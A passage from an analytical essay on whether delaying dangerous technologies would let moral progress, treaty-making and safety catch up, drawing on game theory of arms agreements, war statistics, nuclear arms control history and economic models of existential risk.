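People might correct such mistakes by thinking harder about ethics. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes his essay with Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) considers whether this would lead people to the same moral views. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people with power would form an accurate view of what makes the future good and act on it, even under reasonably good conditions and after a deliberate long reflection.

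They do not find present agreement very reassuring. People with different moral views all want health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants will start to want different worlds. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, when the US government was pressing the church to give it up, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Above all, people have not reflected for long, and views that are close now may end up very far apart after much more reflection.

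MacAskill and Moorhouse then argue that the prospects are poor whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truth will probably strike most people as alien, so they may refuse to act on it even if they learn it. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions have no reason to end up with the same values. As evidence that good intentions are weak, they calculate that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn each year.

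The comparison with walkers assumes that reflection has no common endpoint. Mathematicians also start with different views, but proofs lead them to agree, and Huemer thinks ethics is similar. Even if he is wrong, delaying a dangerous technology could be worthwhile without full agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse are asking a different question, whether humanity would achieve most of the future's potential value. People with incompatible ideals can still agree that nobody should risk human extinction. They can also bargain, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the more likely route to a very good future.

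### A century of waiting

Huemer's theory predicts that people in 2126 will probably have somewhat better values than people today, because reformers will have had several more generations to work. Singer's theory predicts wider concern for animals and future people, as long as people still have to justify themselves to one another. If Cofnas is right, only groups that can press their own claims or attract sympathy will gain, and those gains could be lost if ordinary people lost political power. Hanson expects values to keep drifting, with nothing to correct them before the end of the century. MacAskill and Moorhouse would expect more reflection to produce better-informed disagreement.

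Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, call moral progress "not inevitable or perhaps even probable". On their theory, whether moral views improve depends on how safe people feel, so a delay enforced by threats between rival states could make those views worse. Anderson's approach suggests that the form of the delay also matters. During a slowdown, people could try limited versions of a technology and hear from those affected, whereas under a complete ban they would be debating something nobody had experienced.

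The past three centuries fit these conditional forecasts better than a prediction of steady improvement. A delay from 1700 to 1800 would have ended with a far larger slave trade. A delay from 1800 to 1900 would have ended with slavery outlawed throughout the Americas. By the end of a delay from 1900 to 2000, women would have gained the vote in nearly every democracy, but many genocides would also have taken place and billions of animals would have been in factory farms.

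## Whether states have become better at keeping peace and agreements

States with incompatible values can still cooperate if each expects to lose by breaking an agreement. Game theorists analyse this with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states have promised not to build a new missile. In any year when both keep the promise, each gets a payoff of R (the reward). If both build, each gets P (the punishment). If only one builds, it gets T (the temptation) and the other gets S (the sucker's payoff). T is the highest payoff, followed by R, P and S. In a single year, each state does better by building, whatever the other does, because T is greater than R and P is greater than S. So both build and get P, although both would have preferred R.

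Repetition can change this. Suppose each state threatens to build forever once it has caught the other cheating. Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor δ, which is the weight a government gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Keeping the promise is worth R every year, or R/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating is worth T once and P every year afterwards, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

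δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A government with a discount factor of 0.8 gets 15 by keeping the promise and 9 by cheating, so it keeps the promise. With a discount factor of 0.3 it would get about 4.3 by keeping the promise and 5.4 by cheating.

Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If the rival takes k years to discover the missiles, the cheater collects T for k years, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). In the example, the threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to 0.71 if detection takes two years and to 0.87 if it takes five. A leader who has an 80% chance of surviving each year in office and cares only about their time in office will keep the agreement if the rival would detect cheating within three years, but not if detection would take four.

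The model shows only that cooperation is possible. If each state expects the other to build, both will build, and neither can do better by changing course alone. Permanent retaliation is also dangerous when inspectors make mistakes. With a 5% chance of a false report each year, about half of all agreements would collapse within 14 years even if nobody cheated. Payoffs also change with power. If a state grows strong enough to do fairly well in an arms race, so that its P rises from 1 to 2.5, its threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8. It may then abandon an agreement it used to keep, even though its leaders are as patient and skilled as before.

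### The claimed decline of war

If states had become better at cooperating, one would expect fewer or smaller wars. The best-known case that this has happened is the psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He argued that most kinds of violence had declined over the centuries, and that the great powers had not fought one another directly since the 1950s. He attributed the decline in violence partly to stronger governments and trade, and partly to better reasoning, which he linked to rising IQ scores. *Apparent decline of war*, a news item from about the same time, reports that annual battle deaths worldwide had fallen by more than 90% since the late 1940s.

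Pinker compared wars by the share of the world's population they killed. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, object that this inflates ancient wars. Historians often put the deaths in China's An Lushan rebellion of 755–763 at 13 million, when the world had about 240 million people. Scaled to the world's population in 2015, that becomes about 390 million deaths, compared with about 230 million for the Second World War scaled the same way. But the figure of 13 million comes from a fall in the tax census, and the rebellion may have reduced the number of census-takers as well as taxpayers. The true number could be ten times smaller. The share killed is the right measure of one person's risk of dying in a war, but a war that kills ten million people is just as great a failure of diplomacy if the world's population has doubled.

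Cirillo and Taleb collected 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. Without adjusting death tolls for population growth, conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, though the gaps varied widely. If such wars occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance of going at least sixty years without one is about 52%. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the data support neither a rise nor a fall in the danger.

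The wide variation in the size of wars makes the problem worse. A few hundred people are enough to estimate average human height because heights cluster around the average, but war deaths have no such typical size. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, found that the larger wars fit a power law, in which the chance that a war kills x people is proportional to x^(−α). He estimated α at about 1.53, which makes wars that kill at least 100,000 people only about 3.4 times as common as wars that kill at least a million. A few enormous wars therefore account for most of the deaths, and decades without one are little help in predicting when the next will come.

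If the risk of a war that kills 100 million people is 1% a year, the chance of getting through eighty years without one is 45%. If better diplomacy had halved that risk, the chance would be 67%. Eighty years without such a war therefore favour the lower risk by only about three to two. They are much stronger evidence against a high risk, since at 3% a year the chance of avoiding such a war for that long would be about 9%.

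Clauset tested whether the peace since 1945 was unusual. His figures, which he restated in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter of these wars. States began 19 large wars between 1823 and 1939, about one every six years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every thirteen. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories, keeping each war's starting date but drawing its size at random from the historical record. About 62% of these histories contained a 64-year stretch at least as peaceful as the one after 1940.

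The 62% figure counts peaceful stretches anywhere in the 181 years. If large wars arrived at the same average rate throughout, a single stretch chosen in advance would have about a 15% chance of containing five or fewer large wars. That makes the post-war record look more unusual, but people chose to study the period because it was peaceful. Clauset recognises that 95 wars are too few to detect a moderate change. He calculates that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before anyone could confidently distinguish it from luck. The danger of large wars may have halved, but his results count against a much larger fall.

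The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a gloomier conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to a review in Law & Liberty, he found that war had not declined over two centuries by any measure, and that the rate at which states started conflicts had risen. That rate fell after the Cold War, but *Trends in International Warfare*, a summary from his research group, reports that extremely lethal wars are no less likely than they were in the 1930s. Braumoeller also doubted that enlightened ideas make states more peaceful, since people have often gone to war to spread them.

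Much of this research relies on the Correlates of War, a database that the economist Michael Spagat considers unfit for the purpose. In The Dupuy Institute's *The Decline of Conventional War* (2023), he points out that for the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries it includes only wars between states that Britain or France recognised, which leaves out sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. If the early record omits many wars, researchers could miss a real decline. Dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of states that could fight can instead suggest a decline that didn't happen. An increase from 50 states to 200 raises the number of pairs from 1,225 to 19,900, so the rate per pair would fall by about 94% even if the number of wars stayed the same.

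Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counts 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946. Eight of them were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. Thirteen conflicts caused at least 1,000 battle deaths each, the most since 1992. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people, or about three in every 100,000. The war between Russia and Ukraine caused 62% of the battle deaths, so a single ceasefire could greatly change the total. One or two violent years cannot prove that states have become worse at keeping the peace, for the same reason that sixty quiet years could not prove they had become better. But the recent surge removes much of the trend that optimists relied on in 2011.

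### Which treaties work

Treaties are a more direct test of cooperation because researchers can compare what states promised with what happened. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security had no measurable effect overall.

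Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, enforcement through measures such as financial penalties or expulsion was the one feature of treaty design associated with better results. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. This fits the repeated game, in which detecting cheating matters only because it leads to retaliation. However, states may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, in which case the enforcement clause reflects their commitment without causing their compliance.

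The review's results are a reason to doubt that states become more cooperative simply by signing more treaties, of which there are now over 250,000. The results do not show that other treaties are useless, because many have had little rigorous study and it is hard to measure wars that a security treaty prevented. The review also excluded agreements between two countries, which include most of the nuclear limits between Washington and Moscow. Each side could enforce those limits by building more weapons itself, without needing a penalty clause.

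### How the Montreal Protocol changed the payoffs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the main environmental success, with about 98% of ozone-depleting substances now phased out. Manufacturers could make substitutes at an acceptable cost, so countries gave up less by complying. The protocol also banned members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed outside, and later from buying products such as refrigerators that contained them. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer places to buy or sell. In the earlier example, a trade penalty of two points would cut T from 5 to 3, the same as R. The threshold would fall to zero, so even a government that ignored the future would gain nothing by defecting.

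Poorer countries reasonably complained that richer ones had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer and now wanted everyone to pay for new equipment. The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten more years to comply. In 1990 its members agreed to create a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

The negotiators also made the protocol easy to revise. Expert panels report at least every four years, and members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds all members, without waiting for each parliament to ratify it. The original text only required members to halve their use of CFCs. In 1990 the members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. A government that was unsure of the science in 1987 could therefore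 accept a modest first step, knowing the members could strengthen it later.

Detection was still slow. Emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, began rising again after about 2012. Scientists reported the rise in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China a year later, and emissions then fell sharply. Factories had cheated for about five years, but the agreement survived because the other members did not retaliate by making CFCs again.

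The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gases for industrial countries, lacked most of these features. Fossil fuels had no cheap substitute across the economy, and members did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out. The United States never ratified the protocol. A country that missed its target was supposed to make larger cuts in the next period, but it could avoid this by leaving, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. The protocol was also slow to revise. New targets for the years to 2020 were agreed in 2012 but did not take effect until the last day of 2020, because too few members had ratified them. The countries that stayed in met their first targets, partly by buying credits from elsewhere, but global emissions kept rising.

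Kyoto's negotiators in 1997 faced a harder problem than Montreal's had in 1987, so the different results don't show that diplomats had forgotten how to cooperate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in 2007 that, by the American government's own estimates, the United States would have gained from giving up CFCs even if no other country had. Protecting the ozone layer was therefore hardly a prisoner's dilemma for the largest producer, and the Montreal Protocol's design brought in countries with weaker reasons to act.

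### Nuclear learning and unlearning

Nuclear rivals learned some lessons quickly. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline". They and Britain also banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. They left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes, because they could not agree on inspections.

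In the same year, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 probably helped by giving most states some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb. But many states also had American or Soviet protection, or had never wanted nuclear weapons. The treaty also didn't stop North Korea, which left it and tested a nuclear weapon.

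The superpowers began to limit their arsenals in 1972, once satellites allowed each to count the other's missile silos. Better detection meant there was less to gain from cheating, as the game predicts. In 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". A 1987 treaty eliminated a category of missiles, and a 1991 treaty cut long-range weapons. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000.

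The two countries then dismantled most of these agreements. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. It left the 1987 treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of testing a banned missile. The last agreement, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the two largest nuclear arsenals had no binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports. President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not accept.

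Trump wanted a treaty that included China, which has more than 600 warheads and may have about 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each, so China has little reason to accept limits while it is so far behind. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes an American official who called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate". Russia replied that any wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

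In November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen, repeated the 1985 statement and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set out no steps towards limits. A day later Russia's deputy foreign minister said there was no basis for expecting talks soon, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026).

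Some of the Cold War's practical measures have survived. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that Washington and Moscow still run risk reduction centres around the clock and warn each other before certain missile launches. On 11 September 2001, American officials used their centre to assure Moscow that the heightened US alert was not aimed at Russia. China has far fewer such arrangements with Russia and barely any with the United States.

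### Close calls

Nuclear war may have been closer on several occasions than the public knew. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and Vasili Arkhipov, another officer on board, talked him out of it. In November 1979 an American warning computer showed a massive Soviet attack because it was running a training program by mistake. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile because Norway's advance notice had never reached them.

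These cases show that accidents and misunderstandings can bring nuclear powers close to war, but counting them does not give the chance of war, because nobody knows how likely each one was to lead to it. In 2014, the think tank Chatham House listed 13 incidents of near nuclear use. In 2018, Seth Baum and colleagues listed 60 using a broader definition. The combined risk of nuclear war from the 13 incidents was about 1.3% if each had one chance in 1,000 of leading to it, and about 75% if each had one chance in ten.

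The dates of known incidents also cannot show whether governments are improving. Arkhipov's part in the crisis became widely known only in 2002, forty years later, so recent decades may look calm because the files are still secret. Governments did fix some specific faults. After 1979, for example, the American military built a separate site for testing its warning software. But one pair of rivals does not automatically learn from another. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, Pakistan complained that India had not told it promptly.

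### Skill and power

States have accumulated techniques for cooperation. Diplomats in 2026 know much more than their predecessors in 1962 about inspections, crisis communication and treaties that members can tighten. States have also reused what worked. In 2016 they agreed to reduce HFCs through the Montreal Protocol and its existing fund, although the treaty was written to protect the ozone layer and HFCs do not harm it.

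States' willingness to use these techniques depends much more on their relations with one another. Reagan and Gorbachev led two powers with roughly equal arsenals, and Gorbachev badly wanted to spend less on weapons. The five main nuclear powers repeated the two leaders' declaration in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. States can also lose these skills through disuse. No American or Russian inspector has counted warheads at the other country's bases under New START since 2020, and written procedures cannot fully replace that experience.

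An agreement to delay a dangerous technology would therefore have to survive changes in which states are strong and which expect to win. Some treaties have survived such changes, including the test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they required the strongest powers to give up relatively little. Treaties that directly limited the two largest arsenals have not lasted as long. The longest, the 1987 ban on a category of missiles, was in force for 31 years.

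## Whether wisdom can catch up with technological power

It is hard to believe that humanity will ever be wise enough to live safely with everything it invents, because agreements between rival states tend to fail when the balance of power behind them shifts. Sagan and Ord hoped it would be. According to the time-of-perils hypothesis, today's high existential risk will fall to a low level and stay there if people survive long enough to learn to control their new power.

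Anyone who thinks the danger is high today, yet expects humanity to have a long future, needs something like this hypothesis. People who think the danger is high usually point to how destructive technology has become. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning implies that risk will rise. To expect risk to fall, one has to believe that people will soon become much better at managing it.

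### How short and how safe

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, worked out how soon, and how much better. He started from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same chance of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in both cases, because when the risk is lower, the cut is less likely to save the world, but a saved world can expect to last longer. At a risk of 20%, the cut saves the world two times in a hundred, and a saved world can expect five centuries, counting this one, while at 2% the cut saves the world two times in a thousand, and a saved world can expect fifty centuries.

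The time of perils changes this result. Suppose that risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops to a lower level, s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

f·v·[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f·r·(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹·v(1 − s)/s

The first term is always less than one century. The second multiplies the chance that the action saves the world, f·r, by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future that follows them. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, a 10% cut is worth 16 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01%, it is worth 160. (Thorstad's text attaches the figure of 160 to a later risk of 0.1%, but his table and formula give 16.)

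The value falls quickly if the dangerous period is longer or the later period is less safe. With a later risk of 1%, the same cut is worth only 1.6 centuries. With a later risk of 0.1% but ten dangerous centuries instead of two, it is worth 2.8, because humanity has only a 13% chance of surviving the other nine. In *High risk, low reward*, which uses the same model, Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% daily risk of death, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has good reason to take precautions, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

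Thorstad asked whether preventing extinction has astronomical value, and the case for delay does not depend on the answer. But the length of the dangerous period matters for both questions. If the risk is 20% per century, each extra century before humanity reaches safety reduces its chance of getting there by a fifth.

### Sanity, unity and patience

Bostrom's optimist predicts a rising "sanity level", with people becoming less prejudiced and more used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad accepts that this may happen, and that people might then take existential risk more seriously. But he objects that these are moderate, familiar trends, whereas risk would have to fall 200-fold to go from 20% per century to 0.1%. Bostrom himself did not claim that greater sanity alone would be enough.

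Ord's civilisational virtues might achieve more, since humanity could acquire them even if individuals stayed the same. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines two of these virtues, unity and patience. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to care equally about everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, so he reasons that existential risk would matter to it at most twenty times as much. Even if risk fell in proportion, it would only drop from 20% per century to 1%.

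This calculation leaves out most of what unity could do. Two governments in a prisoner's dilemma may both care intensely about avoiding war and still build missiles. A treaty that both could enforce might cut the risk by much more than a factor of twenty, because the reduction would not depend on how many people each government cared about. Making such a treaty last for centuries is the harder problem, and the record of nuclear arms control gives little reason for optimism.

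Thorstad doubts that a mostly impatient public would make great sacrifices for people in the far future, or tolerate a government much more patient than itself. But if the risk of catastrophe is 20% per century, people have selfish reasons to reduce it, because someone who would otherwise live eighty years has about a 16% chance of seeing the catastrophe. At 1% per century, that chance is only 0.8%. Self-interest might bring risk down from a very high level, but getting from 1% to 0.01% would probably take the patience that Thorstad doubts people will develop.

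Sagan also hoped that settling other planets would protect humanity. Thorstad replies that this would mainly help against natural disasters such as asteroid strikes. Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes over the next century at one in 10,000, but the total existential risk at one in six. Anyone able to spread an engineered plague to every person on Earth could probably get it to Mars too.

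### Whether richer societies buy safety

The economic argument for a time of perils does not require anyone to become wiser. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) proposed that existential risk follows a "Kuznets curve", rising and then falling as a society gets richer. Economists had suggested that pollution follows the same pattern because poor countries accept smoke in exchange for factories, while rich ones can afford to clean it up.

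Aschenbrenner later rebuilt the argument with the economist Philip Trammell in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They begin by supposing that the risk in any year depends only on how advanced technology is. Adding up the yearly risks over the whole future gives the cumulative risk, X, and the chance of survival is exp(−X).

Suppose, for example, that humanity has to spend a century at a stage of technology that carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, and that there is no risk afterwards. X is then 0.2, so the chance of survival is 82%. If technology advanced twice as fast, the dangerous stage would last fifty years and the chance of survival would be 90%. At half the speed, the stage would last two centuries and the chance would be 67%. If technology stopped during the dangerous stage, the risk would continue every year until a catastrophe happened. Even if no later technology is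 safe enough, faster progress does not reduce the chance of survival in this model, because a catastrophe is then certain at any speed.

To explain why risk might eventually fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. The yearly risk becomes

k·Aᵅ·xᵝ

where k is a constant, A is the most that people could consume with their technology and x is the share that they actually consume. They give up the rest, for instance by banning risky ways of making things or by paying for pandemic monitoring.

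The result depends on several assumptions. α is positive, so new technology raises risk unless people respond. β is greater than α, so a society can always reduce risk by holding its consumption steady and spending the gains from new technology on safety. β is also greater than 1, so each further sacrifice adds less safety than the one before. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if γ is 1, and about a third as much if γ is 1.5. Finally, the planner chooses the best balance between consumption and safety, although it may care very little about the distant future.

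A poor society then adopts every risky technology because it badly needs the extra output. A rich society puts more weight on safety, so it gives up a growing share of its consumption and risk falls. If γ is greater than 1, risk falls fast enough to leave some chance of surviving indefinitely; otherwise, a catastrophe is certain in the long run.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, γ is 1.5 and the risk today is about 0.1% a year. The risk starts to fall around 2049, and humanity's chance of survival from now on is about 65%. But in the long run, yearly risk shrinks by only 0.4% a year. At that pace, it would take roughly 1,200 years from its peak to reach the 0.1% per century in Thorstad's example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some values to make the pattern easy to see, so this is not a forecast. But it means that a society can be past peak risk and still face many dangerous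 centuries.

An immediate ten-year leap in technology would raise the simulated chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten years of risk. Faster growth can also make people safer before they become any richer, since a society that expects a better future will sacrifice more to protect it.

### When the danger comes from inventing

A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, doubted that a society would remain in danger if growth stopped for a thousand years, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. That reasoning holds only for some dangers. An experiment with an unfamiliar virus poses a transition risk, because it threatens nobody unless someone carries it out. But nuclear missiles add to background risk, because they stay dangerous even when research stops.

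The 2024 version of the model can include transition risk by making yearly risk proportional to the speed of invention raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ, but the same inventions take half as long, so their total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). When ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the total. The economist Charles Jones compares this case to Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger more quickly does not change the odds of each pull. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk, because simultaneous experiments make one another more dangerous. Stopping for good minimizes transition risk, because the later experiments never happen.

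A good policy response makes acceleration less dangerous. Once a society has begun to pay for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1). That limit is 5 if β is 2 and γ is 1.5, compared with 1 without any policy response. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates this benefit by assuming that one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new diseases can do that, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

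Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a more cautious claim in a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). They find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate stays positive as long as there is any background risk. Slowing down lowers the risk if the economy is growing faster than this rate, but makes people both poorer and less safe if it is growing more slowly. A government would still have to work out whether growth was above or below the safest rate.

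### Which objections still apply

Thorstad criticised the 2020 model, in which risk rises with consumption. He objected that most people who fear extinction worry about engineered diseases or rogue AI, which come from better technology rather than higher consumption. The 2024 model makes risk depend directly on technology, so his objection applies only to the 2020 model.

His objection that money and labour can't always buy safety still has some force. With present technology, no amount of spending would stop a large asteroid, and a method for deflecting one could also serve as a weapon. Unlike the 2020 model, the 2024 model doesn't divide workers between a consumption industry and a safety industry, but it assumes that a society can always make itself safer by spending its gains on protection. That assumption will be false if an attack with some future technology costs far less than any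 defence against it.

Thorstad's political objection applies to both versions. Everyone benefits from safety no matter who pays for it, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also lists lack of coordination as something that could prevent the fall in risk. Another commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that fear of being conquered can lead countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. Such failures happen even in rich countries. The United States was one of the richest in 1925, but it took another 48 years to act on leaded petrol.

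Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which faster technology is disastrous. In it, safety improves over time regardless of technology, so the risk at time t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology stays at its starting level of 1, the cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the chance of survival falls to 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, a catastrophe is certain. In a world like this, delaying technology helps because people become safer while they wait.

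### What makes wisdom grow

Some kinds of wisdom grow as time passes. Huemer's moral reformers, for example, need a new generation to grow up with the norms that the last one established. Other kinds depend on technology. Meteorologists needed satellites and fast computers to improve their forecasts, and people had to drive cars before they learned to fit them with seat belts. Slowing all technology would give the first kind of wisdom time to catch up but would hold back the second.

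The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2014 that faster progress in every field does little for humanity's long-run prospects, because it brings problems sooner along with their solutions. People create almost all the dangers that could permanently ruin their future, and natural threats are too rare for a few years' head start to matter much. He suggested that if the world of 1800 had suddenly become as advanced as that of 1900, people would have enjoyed the nineteenth century more, but the same later events would have come a hundred years sooner.

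The same reasoning applies to slowing technology down. Suppose a cheap method of making deadly viruses is due in 2050, and a vaccine system that can stop them is due in 2060.

| | No delay | All research stops for 20 years | Only work on the virus method stops for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus method arrives | 2050 | 2070 | 2070 |
| Vaccine system is ready | 2060 | 2080 | 2060 |

Stopping all research delays the ten dangerous years between the two inventions without shortening them. If only work on the virus method stops, the vaccines arrive ten years before it and there are no dangerous years. If all research instead ran at half speed from 2030, the virus method would arrive in 2070 and the vaccines in 2090, so people would be unprotected for twenty years.

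The benefit in the last column depends on whether vaccine researchers can work without the virus method. If they had to test their system for ten years on viruses made that way before finishing it, it would not be ready until 2080, and the delay would achieve nothing. But even a pause in all research could help if the missing protection were a treaty, because diplomats could keep negotiating.

Christiano seems to disagree with Trammell and Aschenbrenner about speed largely because they differ on how dangerous the world already is. A ten-year leap forward helps in the simulation because it skips ten years that each carry a risk of about 0.1%. Christiano thought that, apart from climate change and a very bad nuclear war, people barely had the means to ruin the future permanently yet. If he was right, a leap forward would skip very little risk.

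Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay by Ord, examines the value of speeding up progress if humanity will eventually end. Suppose life is worth 10 units this year and improves by one unit a year, and humanity has five years left. The total value is 60. If all progress jumps ahead by a year and the end comes on the same date, the total rises to 65. But if progress causes the end, for instance by leading to a fatal invention, the end also comes a year sooner, and the total falls to 50 because humanity reaches the better years earlier but has one year fewer.

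Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely. He points out that historians have shown in detail how progress improved people's lives, but their evidence doesn't show whether it is also bringing the end closer. If it is, advancing all progress at once would be a mistake, even though every generation until the last would be better off than the one before.

### Choosing what comes first

Differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who generally favour faster growth, agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering diseases may reduce the danger from pandemics more than changing the speed of all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even a few years of this approach could be valuable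 if transformative AI might arrive soon, and that scientists could pursue it without slowing science as a whole.

Forethought's essay extends the idea to moral and institutional progress. Ord reasons that if advancing everything would be harmful but advancing some parts would help, then advancing only the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything. He thinks this might justify promoting better morals and institutions while delaying some scientific, technological and economic progress. The argument for delay would then not depend on wisdom growing by itself, because people would work to improve it during the wait.

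It is hard to know which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of missile defence. It matters whether an effective shield comes before or after many countries have long-range missiles. But a shield can also be dangerous. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, partly because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

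Researchers may also discover something dangerous while looking for something useful. In one experiment that Nielsen mentions, scientists looking for a way to make mice infertile accidentally made the mousepox virus far more lethal. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who warned in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". This is too strong as a general rule, since a face mask is much harder to misuse than a method for altering viruses. Nielsen himself worries that some cheap and deadly inventions may have no workable defence. Choosing which technology to develop first would not help against those, so people would have to avoid developing them at all.

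### Growth, tolerance and democracy

A broad slowdown might also make people less wise while they waited. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argued that societies tend to become more tolerant, fairer and more democratic when most people's living standards are rising, and tend to regress when living standards stagnate. People compare their lives with their own past and with the lives of others. Friedman thought that when people are doing better than they used to, they worry less about whether other groups are catching up.

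Friedman's evidence is mainly historical. Segregation laws spread through the American South during the hard times of the late nineteenth century, whereas Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in the middle of a long boom. He acknowledged that the Great Depression was a major exception in the United States, where it led to the New Deal, but in Germany it helped bring the Nazis to power. Growth doesn't guarantee tolerance either. The Ku Klux Klan had millions of members in the mid-1920s, when the American economy was growing quickly.

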